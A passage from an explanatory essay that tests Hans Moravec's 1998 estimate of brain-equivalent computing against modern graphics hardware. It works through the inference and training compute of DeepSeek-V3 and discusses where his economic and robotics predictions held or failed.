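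Graphics chips account for the difference. They apply one operation to many numbers at once, which makes them very fast on regular work and slow on programs that keep branching. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, had suggested using special hardware in the peer commentary. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could replace each of Deep Blue's 256 chess chips, adding less than $6,000 to the price of a desktop computer. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps and gave graphics hardware as a strong example, but he thought even its advantage might not last. The advantage has lasted, which helped his forecast. Edge detection and neural networks are both regular work, so FLOP/s on a graphics card is a reasonable measure for the tasks behind his estimate.

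Moravec's ratio of one byte of memory for every operation per second would require about 100,000 gigabytes, but the card has only 16. Memory is usually the first limit people reach with a large AI model.

### Running a model and training one

In 1998 Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, which were already under water. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about half a century.

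By late 2026, AI systems can do most of the tasks that Moravec placed in the "foothills" of human ability. They prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also hold fluent conversations, which Moravec would have ranked as much harder for computers. Progress in controlling a body has been slower, as he predicted.

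The companies with the strongest systems do not publish how much computation they use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3 of December 2024, for a rough calculation. The model stores 671 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and uses 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Each parameter in use takes about one multiplication and one addition. At 50 tokens a second, faster than anyone speaks, the model therefore needs

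3.7 × 10^10 × 2 × 50 = 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s,

about a twenty-seventh of Moravec's figure for the brain. In principle the $999 card is fast enough to run it. But at one byte per parameter the model takes up 671 gigabytes, so it would need the memory of 42 such cards.

Training took far more. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a training step takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model does:

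3.7 × 10^10 × 6 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

A machine running at 10^14 FLOP/s would take about 1,000 years to do this, while one of Moravec's factory computers, running at 10^17 FLOP/s, would take about a year. Moravec expected people to train a system once on a very large machine and then copy the result, which has proved one of the most accurate predictions in his 1998 article.

His economic argument has held up less well. He assumed a supercomputer could do the work of only one person at a time, and concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. In practice, companies train a model once and run it in data centres for millions of customers, who share the cost. The strongest systems came from the few organisations with the largest computers, years before those systems could run at home. This also answers Hanson's question about whose computer matters. These systems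 depended on the largest computers, and the date when $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations a second had little effect on when they arrived.

If the roughly 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s used by DeepSeek-V3 is enough to write working programs and answer questions on most subjects, then 10^14 is not obviously too little for a brain. The newest systems may use much more, especially when many copies work on one problem, but 27 copies of DeepSeek-V3 would fit within Moravec's estimate. However, a language model does only part of a brain's work. It does not have to control a body, and it normally stops learning when its training ends. Its success also doesn't show that a brain needs 10^14 operations per second, just as a phone's ability to play grandmaster chess doesn't show how much of his brain Kasparov used to play.

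Moravec had in mind a robot that could see, move and deal with people as well as a person does, using an onboard computer that cost about $1,000. Computing hardware that performs 10^14 operations a second, his estimate of what the robot would need, now sells for roughly that price, but nobody has yet built such a robot with a computer of any size. A robot that did all this with 10^14 operations a second would prove that his estimate is sufficient.
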